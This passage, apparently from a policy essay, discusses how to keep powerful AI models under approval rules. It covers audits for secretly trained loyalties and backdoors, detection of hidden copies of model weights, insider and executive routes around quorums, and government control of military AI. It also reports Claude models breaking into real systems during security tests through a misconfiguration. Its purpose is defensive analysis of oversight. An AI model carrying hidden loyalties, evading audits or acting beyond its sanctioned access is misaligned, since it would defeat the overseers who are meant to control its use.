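An auditor can check the record by repeating parts of the training and comparing the results with the saved checkpoints. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and an auditor repeats 100 at random. If someone made unrecorded changes in 300 segments, the chance of repeating at least one of them is about 95%. If they changed only one segment, the chance is 1%. The auditor should therefore always repeat the last segments before release as well, because a loyalty added there is the most likely to last.

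Repeating the training reveals only changes that are missing from the record. If the poisoned data is in the record, the auditor will produce the same poisoned model. AI chips also don't always reproduce a calculation exactly, so the auditor has to allow small differences, and somebody might be able to hide a change within them.

### When detection is weak

Controlling who can change the training may reduce the risk more than testing the finished model. Suppose 30 engineers can each add training data alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corruptible. The chance that at least one is corruptible is 26%. If every addition needs two engineers, the relevant risk is that at least two are corruptible, which has a chance of about 4%. If every corruptible engineer acting alone planted a hidden loyalty, a test that catches 10% of such loyalties would lower the chance of an undetected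 one only from 26% to about 24%. The 4% figure assumes that the second engineer would recognise poisoned data, which is difficult when it looks harmless.

Auditors also need tools that the people under suspicion didn't build. Most of the recent methods use AI models as investigators, judges or monitors, and those models should come from a different developer than the suspect model. An outside organisation could build its own tools and keep some of its tests secret from the staff who train the suspect model.

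Outside auditors need access to a model's weights to carry out a white-box audit, but sending them a copy would create another way to use the model without the quorum's approval. It would be safer for the auditors to bring their tools to the developer's protected systems, although the developer's staff would then have to inspect the tools and might learn how the tests work.

If an audit finds a loyalty, the developer has to remove it or replace the model. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training. In the models tested, this method removed backdoors more successfully, and researchers did not need to know the trigger. But nobody can certify that it has removed every backdoor, and a loyalty may be harder to remove than a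 fixed response.

A safer remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the suspicious change and repeat the training without that change. Suppose the records from the earlier example, a 13-week training run with weekly checkpoints, show that the suspicious data first entered in week 9. The developer can restart from the end of week 8 and repeat five weeks. If nobody knows when the loyalty entered, no checkpoint is clearly safe, and the developer may have to repeat all 13 weeks. In either case, the developer has to keep the suspect model out of the retraining.

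This remedy depends on keeping old checkpoints, each of which is another copy the approval rule has to cover. Retraining also takes time, and people may still need a model while they wait. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models during use and blocking harmful actions, because developers may never be certain that a model is sound. Approvers could likewise limit a suspect model to tasks where a person, or another company's model, can check each result before anyone acts on it.

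## Can anyone prove that no ungated path exists?

Nobody can prove that a powerful AI model has no ungated path, because the proof would have to cover every computer that might hold a copy. But inspectors can often show that the systems a developer has disclosed work as described. With much more effort, they can show that any hidden use at particular sites is probably below a certain size.

Suppose a developer gives an inspector a list of 12 places where it keeps Model A's weights. The inspector visits all 12 and confirms that nobody can use the model there without three approvals. The results would be the same if another copy existed somewhere else.

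### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should contain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure the material, seal containers and review camera footage.

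Before 1991, Iraq passed these inspections. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers.

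South Africa had to convince inspectors that it was no longer hiding anything. It dismantled its six finished nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, then declared its stock of enriched uranium. To check whether the declaration was complete, inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, estimated how much the plant could have produced, and compared that with the stock. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme, and inspectors visited its sites and interviewed people who had worked on it. The IAEA found no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete.

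That wording is weaker than a claim that the inventory was complete, even though South Africa was cooperating and the inspectors had unusually good records. An AI developer that wants to be believed could cooperate in a similar way, but its inspectors would have a harder job.

### Why a copied model leaves no shortage

Inspectors check nuclear material much as a shop checks its stock:

unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

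Stealing nuclear material leaves a measurable shortfall. If someone takes 25 kilograms of uranium, the closing stock is 25 kilograms short. At large plants, however, measurement error can hide a theft. A 1% error at a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year amounts to 80 kilograms, which is ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

Copying a model changes neither its size nor its fingerprint, so inspecting the original can't show whether anyone has copied it. Inspectors in South Africa could estimate how much uranium the country's plant had produced, but an inspector has no similar way to estimate how many copies of a model a developer has made. Training a model takes months and leaves plenty of records, but copying it can take minutes.

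The nearest substitute is a limit on outgoing data. If the weights have always been kept in an isolated enclave whose only connection carries at most 100 kilobits per second, no more than about 32 gigabytes, or 3% of the model, can have left over that connection in 30 days. An inspector could reasonably conclude, without reading the messages, that nobody had sent a full copy that way. This shows that no copy has left only if the limit has worked since the first checkpoint and nobody has carried a drive out of the enclave. Few developers could show this for a model that existed before its enclave did.

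### Looking for the computers

An unsanctioned copy is of little use until someone runs it, so inspectors can look for unexplained computing instead of hidden files. They would compare the chips a developer has bought with those it can show them, and the electricity its data centres use with the work it reports. They would also check that each running job has been approved.

The same calculation works for chips as for uranium. Suppose a developer has bought 105,000 chips. Inspectors count 100,000 in its data centres and 2,000 in storage, and the developer says it scrapped the other 3,000. If its only evidence is paperwork, those 3,000 chips could be running in 375 servers elsewhere.

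A hidden copy needs very little equipment. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each have 1,536 gigabytes in total, enough for a one-terabyte model and its calculations. They fit in one server and make up 0.008% of a fleet of 100,000 chips. A 1% error in the inspectors' accounts could hide 1,000 chips, or 125 such servers.

Metering electricity has the same difficulty. If each server draws 12 kilowatts, an invented but plausible figure, the fleet's 12,500 servers draw 150 megawatts. A meter for the whole site that is accurate to half a percent leaves 750 kilowatts uncertain, enough to power about 60 servers. A meter on each server would work much better, because it could show that a server was busy when the records listed no job for it. Inspectors would still have to check that the records described the jobs accurately.

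They could also open servers at random and examine what is running. If N is the number of servers, d the number running hidden work, and β the acceptable chance of missing all of them, the number to inspect is roughly

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many containers to check. For 12,500 servers and a 95% chance of success, it gives these results.

| Servers running hidden work | Share of the fleet | Random inspections needed |
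| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.008% | 11,875 |
| 10 | 0.08% | About 3,236 |
| 125 | 1% | About 296 |
| 1,000 | 8% | About 37 |

If each inspection took an hour, one person would need about six working years to find the single server. That also assumes the hidden model is always running. If it runs one hour a day, an inspector who looks at the right server at a random moment has a 4% chance of catching it. Software could check every server daily by collecting attestations, but an undeclared server wouldn't send one.

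The last row is more encouraging, because commanding millions of AI systems takes a large part of a data centre, which a few dozen inspections would probably reveal. Inspectors have little hope of noticing someone who uses one server for a short time to get a single answer about a weapon. Computer accounting is therefore much better suited to the dangers of concentrated power than to small-scale misuse.

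But these figures apply only to declared sites. Sampling 12,500 known servers, or even opening every one, gives no information about a server in a rented office. Satellite images might reveal an undeclared data centre that uses 150 megawatts, but they won't reveal one server that uses about as much electricity as ten American homes.

### Four incidents, of which Anthropic first found three

An organisation can produce an incomplete declaration without meaning to deceive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

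In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online. It had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

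The July search may have been entirely accurate about the transcripts it covered. The mistake was in choosing which transcripts to cover, and reading them more carefully would not have corrected it. Having to give a full set to someone outside the company did correct it, which is a good argument for outside inspection even when the inspectors find nothing themselves.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but undemanding test of the wider search. A search that misses a third of all incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time. The four came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually alike. The search could also cover only transcripts that somebody had kept.

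### What else counts as evidence?

Only formal verification can provide proof, because it shows mathematically that a program follows its specification for every possible input. It can therefore rule out faults that no tester thought of. In 2009 researchers in Australia verified seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Developers could similarly try to prove that an approval program never releases a decryption key without three valid signatures.

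The proof would hold only for that program, and only if its assumptions were true. The seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read protected memory even if the operating system had no faults. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about attacks that avoid software, and their SL5 draft calls for rooms that block the radio signals computers give off. A proof about the approval program also wouldn't show whether somebody had kept an old backup that the key doesn't protect.

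In a red-team exercise, the developer authorises people to look for a way round its controls. If one contractor reaches the weights alone, then one person is enough to get round the whole arrangement. A successful attempt therefore sets an upper limit on the number of people needed, but a failed one doesn't set a lower limit, because a real insider might try something else or have more time. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

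Exercises are more informative when the team starts with the access that real staff have. A team that starts outside the company's network mainly tests the defences against outsiders. The developer could instead ask an infrastructure engineer, a data-labelling contractor and a cloud provider's technician to each see how far they could get, under supervision and with a harmless file in place of the weights. It should also test assumptions that everyone shares. Anthropic's four incidents happened because people thought the test computers were offline, and trying to open a website on one of them would presumably have revealed the mistake.

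Decoys work without a planned exercise. A developer can store files that look like weights, or passwords that nobody has a reason to use, and raise an alarm when someone touches them. If nine decoys sit beside one real file, a thief who can't tell them apart has a 90% chance of opening a decoy first. An engineer who works with the real file every day will know which one it is. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence about the people most able to take the weights, although an alarm would be strong evidence that someone was looking.

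Some of the best evidence of undeclared nuclear sites has come from people who knew about them. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. A whistleblower at an AI company could likewise tell inspectors about a copy they had no reason to look for. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, describes how David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. Robinson's complaint was about culture, not hidden copies, but someone who collects information from across a company is well placed to notice what its reports leave out.

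Whistleblowing is most useful when many people know about a secret copy. If 20 people know and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If only the administrator who made the copy knows, the chance is close to zero. Whistleblowing therefore complements a quorum well, because requiring more people for each path makes the path harder to complete and adds people who might report it. The absence of reports is weaker evidence that no secret copy exists at a company where staff expect to lose their jobs for speaking.

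### Proposals for verifying AI computing

Researchers have proposed building some of this checking into the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Regular checks could reveal that a registered chip had gone missing or moved to another country. They couldn't show what the chip was running, and older chips lack the feature.

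Also in 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways in which countries could check each other's AI computing, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. Several independent checks are harder to defeat than one, because if somebody falsifies the chips' reports, readings from a device that someone else installed may contradict them. However, many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. The proposals also concern work on thousands of high-end chips, and a hidden copy running on eight would be far below that scale.

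Interest in these ideas grew in 2026, when leaders of AI companies began to discuss slowing development and outsiders asked how anyone would verify a slowdown. That is probably easier than ruling out a hidden copy, because training a leading model takes much more hardware than running one.

### A claim that someone can check

Auditors also need to know exactly what they are checking. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, complained that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute.

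"Nobody can use Model A without approval" is a claim of the kind that nobody can check. An honest assurance claim would state its boundary, its assumptions, the smallest violation that the checks could have detected, and the date on which it stops being valid. With the invented fleet of 12,500 servers, it might read like this:

> In March 2027, we found no server running Model A outside the approval system at the two data centres listed below. We inspected 300 of their 12,500 servers, chosen at random and without notice. If 125 or more servers had been running the model without approval all month, we would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. We could easily have missed a smaller number, or use that lasted only a few hours. We assume that nobody at the company knew our selection in advance and that our tools reported accurately what each server was running. We did not look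 for copies anywhere else. This statement expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the company opens another data centre or changes its approval software.

This is much less reassuring than the one-line version, but approvers can act on it. It offers real reassurance against someone taking over a large part of the fleet but almost none against someone using a single server for an afternoon, so approvers worried about the latter can focus on protecting the weights.

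The harm that approvers want to prevent should determine the smallest violation that inspections must be able to detect. The IAEA starts from the eight kilograms of plutonium that a country would need for a first bomb, and from how quickly the country could turn it into a weapon. For separated plutonium, its goal is to detect a diversion within a month. An approval board could similarly decide how many servers, running for how long, would be dangerous, and then work out how many inspections it has to pay for. If one server running for one hour would be dangerous, no affordable number of inspections will be enough.

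An expiry date needs a reason too. Suppose a developer claims that less than a tenth of a model's weights can have left the enclave through a connection limited to 100 kilobits per second. Sending a tenth of a one-terabyte model at that rate takes 93 days, so the claim must expire within 93 days of the weights first entering the enclave. To renew it, the developer would need a reliable count of how much data had actually left.

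Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* partly follows this format. Its section on misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) makes eight numbered claims, lists its limitations and applies to models as they stood on 15 July. One is a claim of completeness, that the company has considered enough of the possible threats. Another, the closest to addressing secret loyalties, is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The public version gives that claim less than a page. Many of the others use phrases such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and it is hard to say what finding would show that they were wrong.

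### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times, with different amounts of access. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the published text.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the August report's section on misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out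 misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples that the public version left out, that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

This was a real check, since readers couldn't have learned that last point from the public report. But a reviewer with only the developer's own document can test little beyond its reasoning. If Anthropic had not known about a stray copy of a model, neither the report nor the review would have mentioned it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

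Four METR researchers had far better access for a review published in November, and spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on what was missing.

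Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research, because it said the evidence could help competitors. That may well be true, but the redaction leaves readers unable to judge the evidence. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access. Unlike a bank examination, that access still depends on the company's consent.

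None of these reviews was meant to find ungated paths, so they can't show approvers that none exist. A reader can't settle the question from Anthropic's published account of its security either. The February *Risk Report* covers the protection of model weights in an appendix of about two pages, and the company redacted the preceding appendix, including its title. Security staff have good reasons to keep some details from attackers. A sensible compromise would be to show those details to an outside auditor and publish the auditor's claim, with its boundary and assumptions.

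The reviews were also out of date when they appeared. The October review came out 97 days after the date Anthropic's report applied to, and the November review 113 days after. An approval system could have changed completely in that time.

### What could the White House Accord's auditors establish?

More outside checks are planned. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. The White House said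 on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027.

Under the accord, auditors are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This is a question about correctness, so an auditor could honestly give a favourable answer at a company where an administrator had a second copy of the best model, as long as the controls on the first copy worked.

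The controls also have a different purpose, which is to monitor what models can do and how they behave, and to stop them from breaking into other systems. The four layers don't mention copies of the weights, or employees who might use a model without permission. A company could include these in its audit, but the accord wouldn't require it to.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing, so two companies could both pass audits of very different depth. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in how the industry answers, but the concern is reasonable because, without agreed standards, a company can shop around for an undemanding auditor.

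Even so, a good auditor could establish a lot. Financial auditors test a company's books in two directions. They trace entries in the books to the goods, to check that the entries are true, and trace goods in the warehouse back to the books, to check that nothing has been left out. Someone auditing an AI developer could pick copies from its inventory of weights and confirm that each is where it should be and that the approval rule covers it. The auditor could then pick storage drives at random and check them for weights missing from the inventory. If 2% of the drives held unlisted weights, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those drives.

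The same approach works for people and for jobs. An auditor could start from the accounts that can open the weights, instead of the company's list of authorised staff, and ask who approved each one. The auditor could also take a random sample of running jobs and look for the approvals behind them. The auditor needs direct access to the systems for this, because an administrator who prepares the sample could leave something out.

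These tests would cover the company's own computers, and its cloud providers' if they agreed to take part. NVIDIA, a signatory, could help extend them. It knows which companies bought chips from it directly, and auditors could compare its sales records with what the developers say they have. The accord doesn't ask for this, and resale would make the records less useful, but auditors would have a list of hardware that didn't come from the developer.

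The standards due in January could require each company to give its auditor a dated inventory of model weights, a list of everyone who can access them and permission to choose samples without notice. An auditor who has none of these can test only the controls that the company decides to show.

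## Can approval bind the leaders of a company or state?

Approval can bind a company's chief executive if people the executive can't dismiss control something the executive needs, such as part of a decryption key. A government is much harder to bind, because it can change the law, order people to hand over their keys and classify the records. A good rule can still make an override slower and more visible, which may deter some leaders.

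Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat to an AI developer, partly because they can demand any permissions they don't already have. A chief executive may be able to bypass a quorum just by giving an instruction, while an engineer would have to do it secretly.

### How a leader can defeat a quorum

The simplest way for leaders to get round approval is to appoint the approvers. Suppose a chief executive wants to misuse a model under a 3-of-5 rule, and each approver the executive doesn't control has an independent 5% chance of being corruptible, as in the earlier examples.

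| Approvers the executive controls | Others who must agree | Chance that enough are corruptible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 5 | 0.12% |
| One | 2 of 4 | 1.4% |
| Two | 1 of 3 | 14% |
| Three | None | 100% |

A leader who can dismiss approvers can keep replacing them until one agrees, even without controlling any of them in advance. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the third most senior official in the department carried out the order. If each replacement approver has an independent 30% chance of agreeing to an improper request, the chance that at least one of five agrees is 83%. The refusals still mattered, because the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

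Leaders can also rewrite an approval rule. If their company can lawfully amend the rule by itself, it restrains them only for as long as they want it to. After Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, the critic Nathan Calvin complained that it had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop development, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic made the change openly and was entitled to make it.

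A leader can attract less attention by ordering an exception to the approval rule than by abolishing the rule. The leader could say that a rival is about to catch up, or that a cyberattack leaves no time to ask the approvers. A head of state can also classify the evidence, which makes it illegal for people who know about the exception to describe it.

Strong security can make the problem worse by concentrating access in a few people. The earlier calculation, in which one administrator with sole access was safer than a hundred of whom any two could act together, did not include the power that sole access gives. Forethought warns that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best models "on security or productivity grounds". A developer that discovers a spy might sensibly cut the number of people with access from 200 to 20, and after a second scare to three. If the chief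 executive is one of the three and dismisses the other two, the model is still well protected from outsiders, but the chief executive has sole access to it.

### Approvers and key holders the leader can't replace

Forethought recommends spreading authority within and between companies, between companies and governments, and between countries. The table shows roughly how well six such remedies might hold up against a determined leader.

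| Remedy | Against a chief executive | Against a government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvers appointed and paid by different bodies | Strong, if the executive can't amend the rule | Weak, if the government can give most of them orders |
| Keys held by separate organisations | Strong, if no unencrypted copy exists | Weak, if enough holders are in one country |
| Training rules that include executives | Useful, if outsiders can check them | Weak, if the government can grant exemptions |
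| Outside evaluators on site | Can expose misuse, but may not be able to stop it | Weak, if the government licenses them |
| Protected whistleblowing | Useful while the work still needs many people | Weak, if the evidence is secret |
| Several suppliers | Limits what one supplier's leader can do | Lets the government replace a supplier that refuses |

To keep approvers independent, a company could let its board, its staff, an outside auditor and two public bodies appoint one each. Only the body that appointed an approver should be able to remove them, and a replacement could wait 30 days before voting, so that a leader can't quickly change the result. Pay also affects independence, since an approver who owns a lot of the company's shares may lose money by refusing a profitable request. The approval rule also has to apply to changes to the rule itself, because if the board can abolish a 3-of-5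 quorum by majority vote, a chief executive only needs to persuade most of the board to remove it.

A formally independent body may still be unable to bind a leader. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back five days later. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The case shows that a body with full legal authority over a leader can lose if everyone it depends on takes the leader's side, although this dispute was not about the misuse of a model.

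A split key is harder for a leader to override than a vote. If separate organisations hold the shares of the key, the chief executive can sack the company's own key holder but would still need two more shares. That protection fails if the company has an unencrypted backup of the model. The executive could also order staff to train another model outside the arrangement, though people would probably notice such a large project.

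A court can order key holders to cooperate, so all the holders in one country may in effect count as one. If the key takes three of five holders to assemble and three are in the United States, the US government could assemble it without asking anyone abroad. With only two there, it would need at least one foreign holder, who could also refuse a proper request. Few governments would accept that risk for a system their armed forces rely on.

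Countries have tried something similar. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use an atomic bomb against another country without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, and in January 1948 the United States persuaded it to give up its veto. The veto had relied on the American promise alone, because Britain never held a key that the bombs needed to work.

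### Rules for training that include executives

Forethought suggests that different human teams keep control of different stages of development, even after AI could do all of it, so that a chief executive couldn't have AI systems build a disloyal model without anyone else's help. Projects that use more computing power would need more people to sign off. Models would refuse to help anyone get round security or insert a secret loyalty, and reviewers would compare people's requests to the models with their official duties. No small group of executives would have much better models, or much more computing power, than everyone else.

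These rules are useful only if nobody can misuse a version of the model that lacks the refusals, such as one kept for testing. Ordinary fine-tuning can also create such a version by accident. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use these versions, or not training them at all, but admits that it is hard to tell a dishonest request from legitimate safety research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal limits on companies like his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). The essay proposes five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to slow development of the most advanced AI.

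*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes three proposed requirements that matter especially for binding executives. Companies would have to assess the risks before they start developing a new model or deploy one internally. A law that applied only to public releases would miss a model that an executive kept for private use. Auditors would use simulated attacks to test how well companies protect their weights. The government, or an organisation it licenses, would do the testing, so the company could not rely only on its own staff.

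HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists the other provisions. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. The government could block a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

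A wait like this would give outsiders time to look for a secret loyalty before the model could pass it on, though with current audits they might well find nothing. An executive could also abuse the exemption by describing the work as safety research, so it would help if someone outside the company had to approve each use. Once the company's own model had passed these checks, none of the five principles would require a chief executive to ask anyone before giving it an ordinary task, so the company would still need its own approval rule.

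### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice if executives broke the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not its rivals did. They would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

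Practice seems to have fallen short of the promise. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says that neither gives them an employee's full access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. An executive who wanted to hide something could give the same reason for refusing access. Letting someone outside the company decide whether a refusal was justified could settle such disputes.

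HotAir, a conservative opinion site, argues that Anthropic and its associates built or funded most of the organisations able to act as evaluators, so the company would in effect be choosing its own judges. The article goes much too far in calling legally separate organisations Anthropic's creatures, but it is fair to ask who pays the evaluators. Anthropic had proposed in June that companies hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Friendships and shared beliefs are harder to rule out than financial ties, especially in such a small field.

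An evaluator also needs the power to stop a bad decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require federal testing of models before release. The testing agency could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the agency missed its deadline. A president could weaken such a check by cutting the agency's staff, without telling it to approve anything. An approval rule meant to restrain leaders should therefore treat a missed deadline as a refusal.

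Whistleblowers may be the only source of evidence if a leader controls the official records. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will know enough to report anything. Forethought therefore also suggests that AI systems alert several independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This would catch a careless executive, but others could avoid detection by first ordering a version of the AI that doesn't send alerts.

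Reports of misuse by a government have to go outside the executive branch, for example to legislators from every major party who are cleared to see secret material. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in the new US Congress might support whistleblower protection for AI staff and compulsory incident reports to Congress. But the president, whom these checks are meant to restrain, could make them much harder to create by vetoing the law, since overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives.

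### Who may switch off a military AI system?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a directive that addresses one of these conflicts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells US military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. No one may "materially modify" such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

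This arose from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

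The memorandum is meant to close a real way around approval. If two engineers at a supplier can send an update to a military system, then without the clause they, or an executive who gives them orders, could change how the system behaves or switch it off during an operation. An unelected chief executive who could disable a country's weapons would have an alarming amount of power. The clause doesn't cover a loyalty that the supplier trained into the model before delivery, because the supplier wouldn't have to modify anything later. To detect such a loyalty, the government depends on the testing that the memorandum also orders, which has all the weaknesses of current audits.

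The clause also takes power away from suppliers and gives it to the state. A company that holds part of a model's key, or has a vote on the model's use, can prevent that use. On a plain reading of the clause, agencies could not accept a quorum in which a company's refusal could block a military system. The memorandum doesn't require a quorum inside the government to replace the company's veto. It also doesn't specify how many officials must approve a change, so one might be enough.

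Its main safeguard is accountability through a chain of command, in which commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for using AI lawfully. This can deter misuse, but unlike approval, it takes effect mainly after the event, and the people at the top of the chain may decide whether anyone investigates. If AI replaces officers who might have refused an unlawful order, the chain becomes much shorter without anyone changing the rules.

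Suppliers that resist may lose government work, because the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, as far as the law allows. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. In principle, the rule could also count against a company that helped with unlawful surveillance, because the policies forbid that too, but the agencies would make that judgement themselves.

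This undermines one of Forethought's main hopes. In 2025 it suggested that contracts would be among the harder safeguards for a leader to remove, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. That still holds for any single contract, but a government with several suppliers can drop the one that objects. Forethought recommended using several suppliers for military AI so that one company's secretly loyal models could not carry out a coup, and the memorandum also calls for models from multiple vendors. That policy also weakens any supplier that wants to refuse the state.

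Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, broadly supports the memorandum. He argues that the government relies on technology it did not design and can't easily replace, so it needs assurance that nobody else can switch it off. He sees the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, and agrees with the emphasis on human responsibility. But he doubts that people will trust this administration to respect its own limits.

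The privacy group EPIC is more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the new memorandum has no framework like the previous policy's, which banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny for others, and that it gives agencies little guidance on protecting people's rights. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, which may never be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains stricter limits, looser ones or neither.

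Nguyen and Horowitz note that the dispute with Anthropic left open who decides what a military AI system may do. It could be the company, the president acting on their own interpretation of the law, the courts or Congress. Nguyen thinks Congress should write the limits into law. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a stronger check that would give Congress a say over major government uses of AI, modelled loosely on Senate confirmation of senior officials. A president could not dismiss members of Congress, but a loyal majority might approve whatever the president asked for.

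Congress is too slow to approve individual military orders. Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons act only on orders that several people have approved, and that courts might be able to veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, many officers could each be in charge of a few weapons. Either arrangement would be compatible with the memorandum, because the approvers would all be public officials.

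### Does sharing a model make it safer?

One objection to spreading control is that each new holder gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Suppose each organisation that holds a model's weights has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year. With five holders, the chance of at least one theft is almost 10%. If the model could help terrorists make a weapon, an approval board might reasonably prefer a single, well-guarded copy, even though its owner would have a monopoly.

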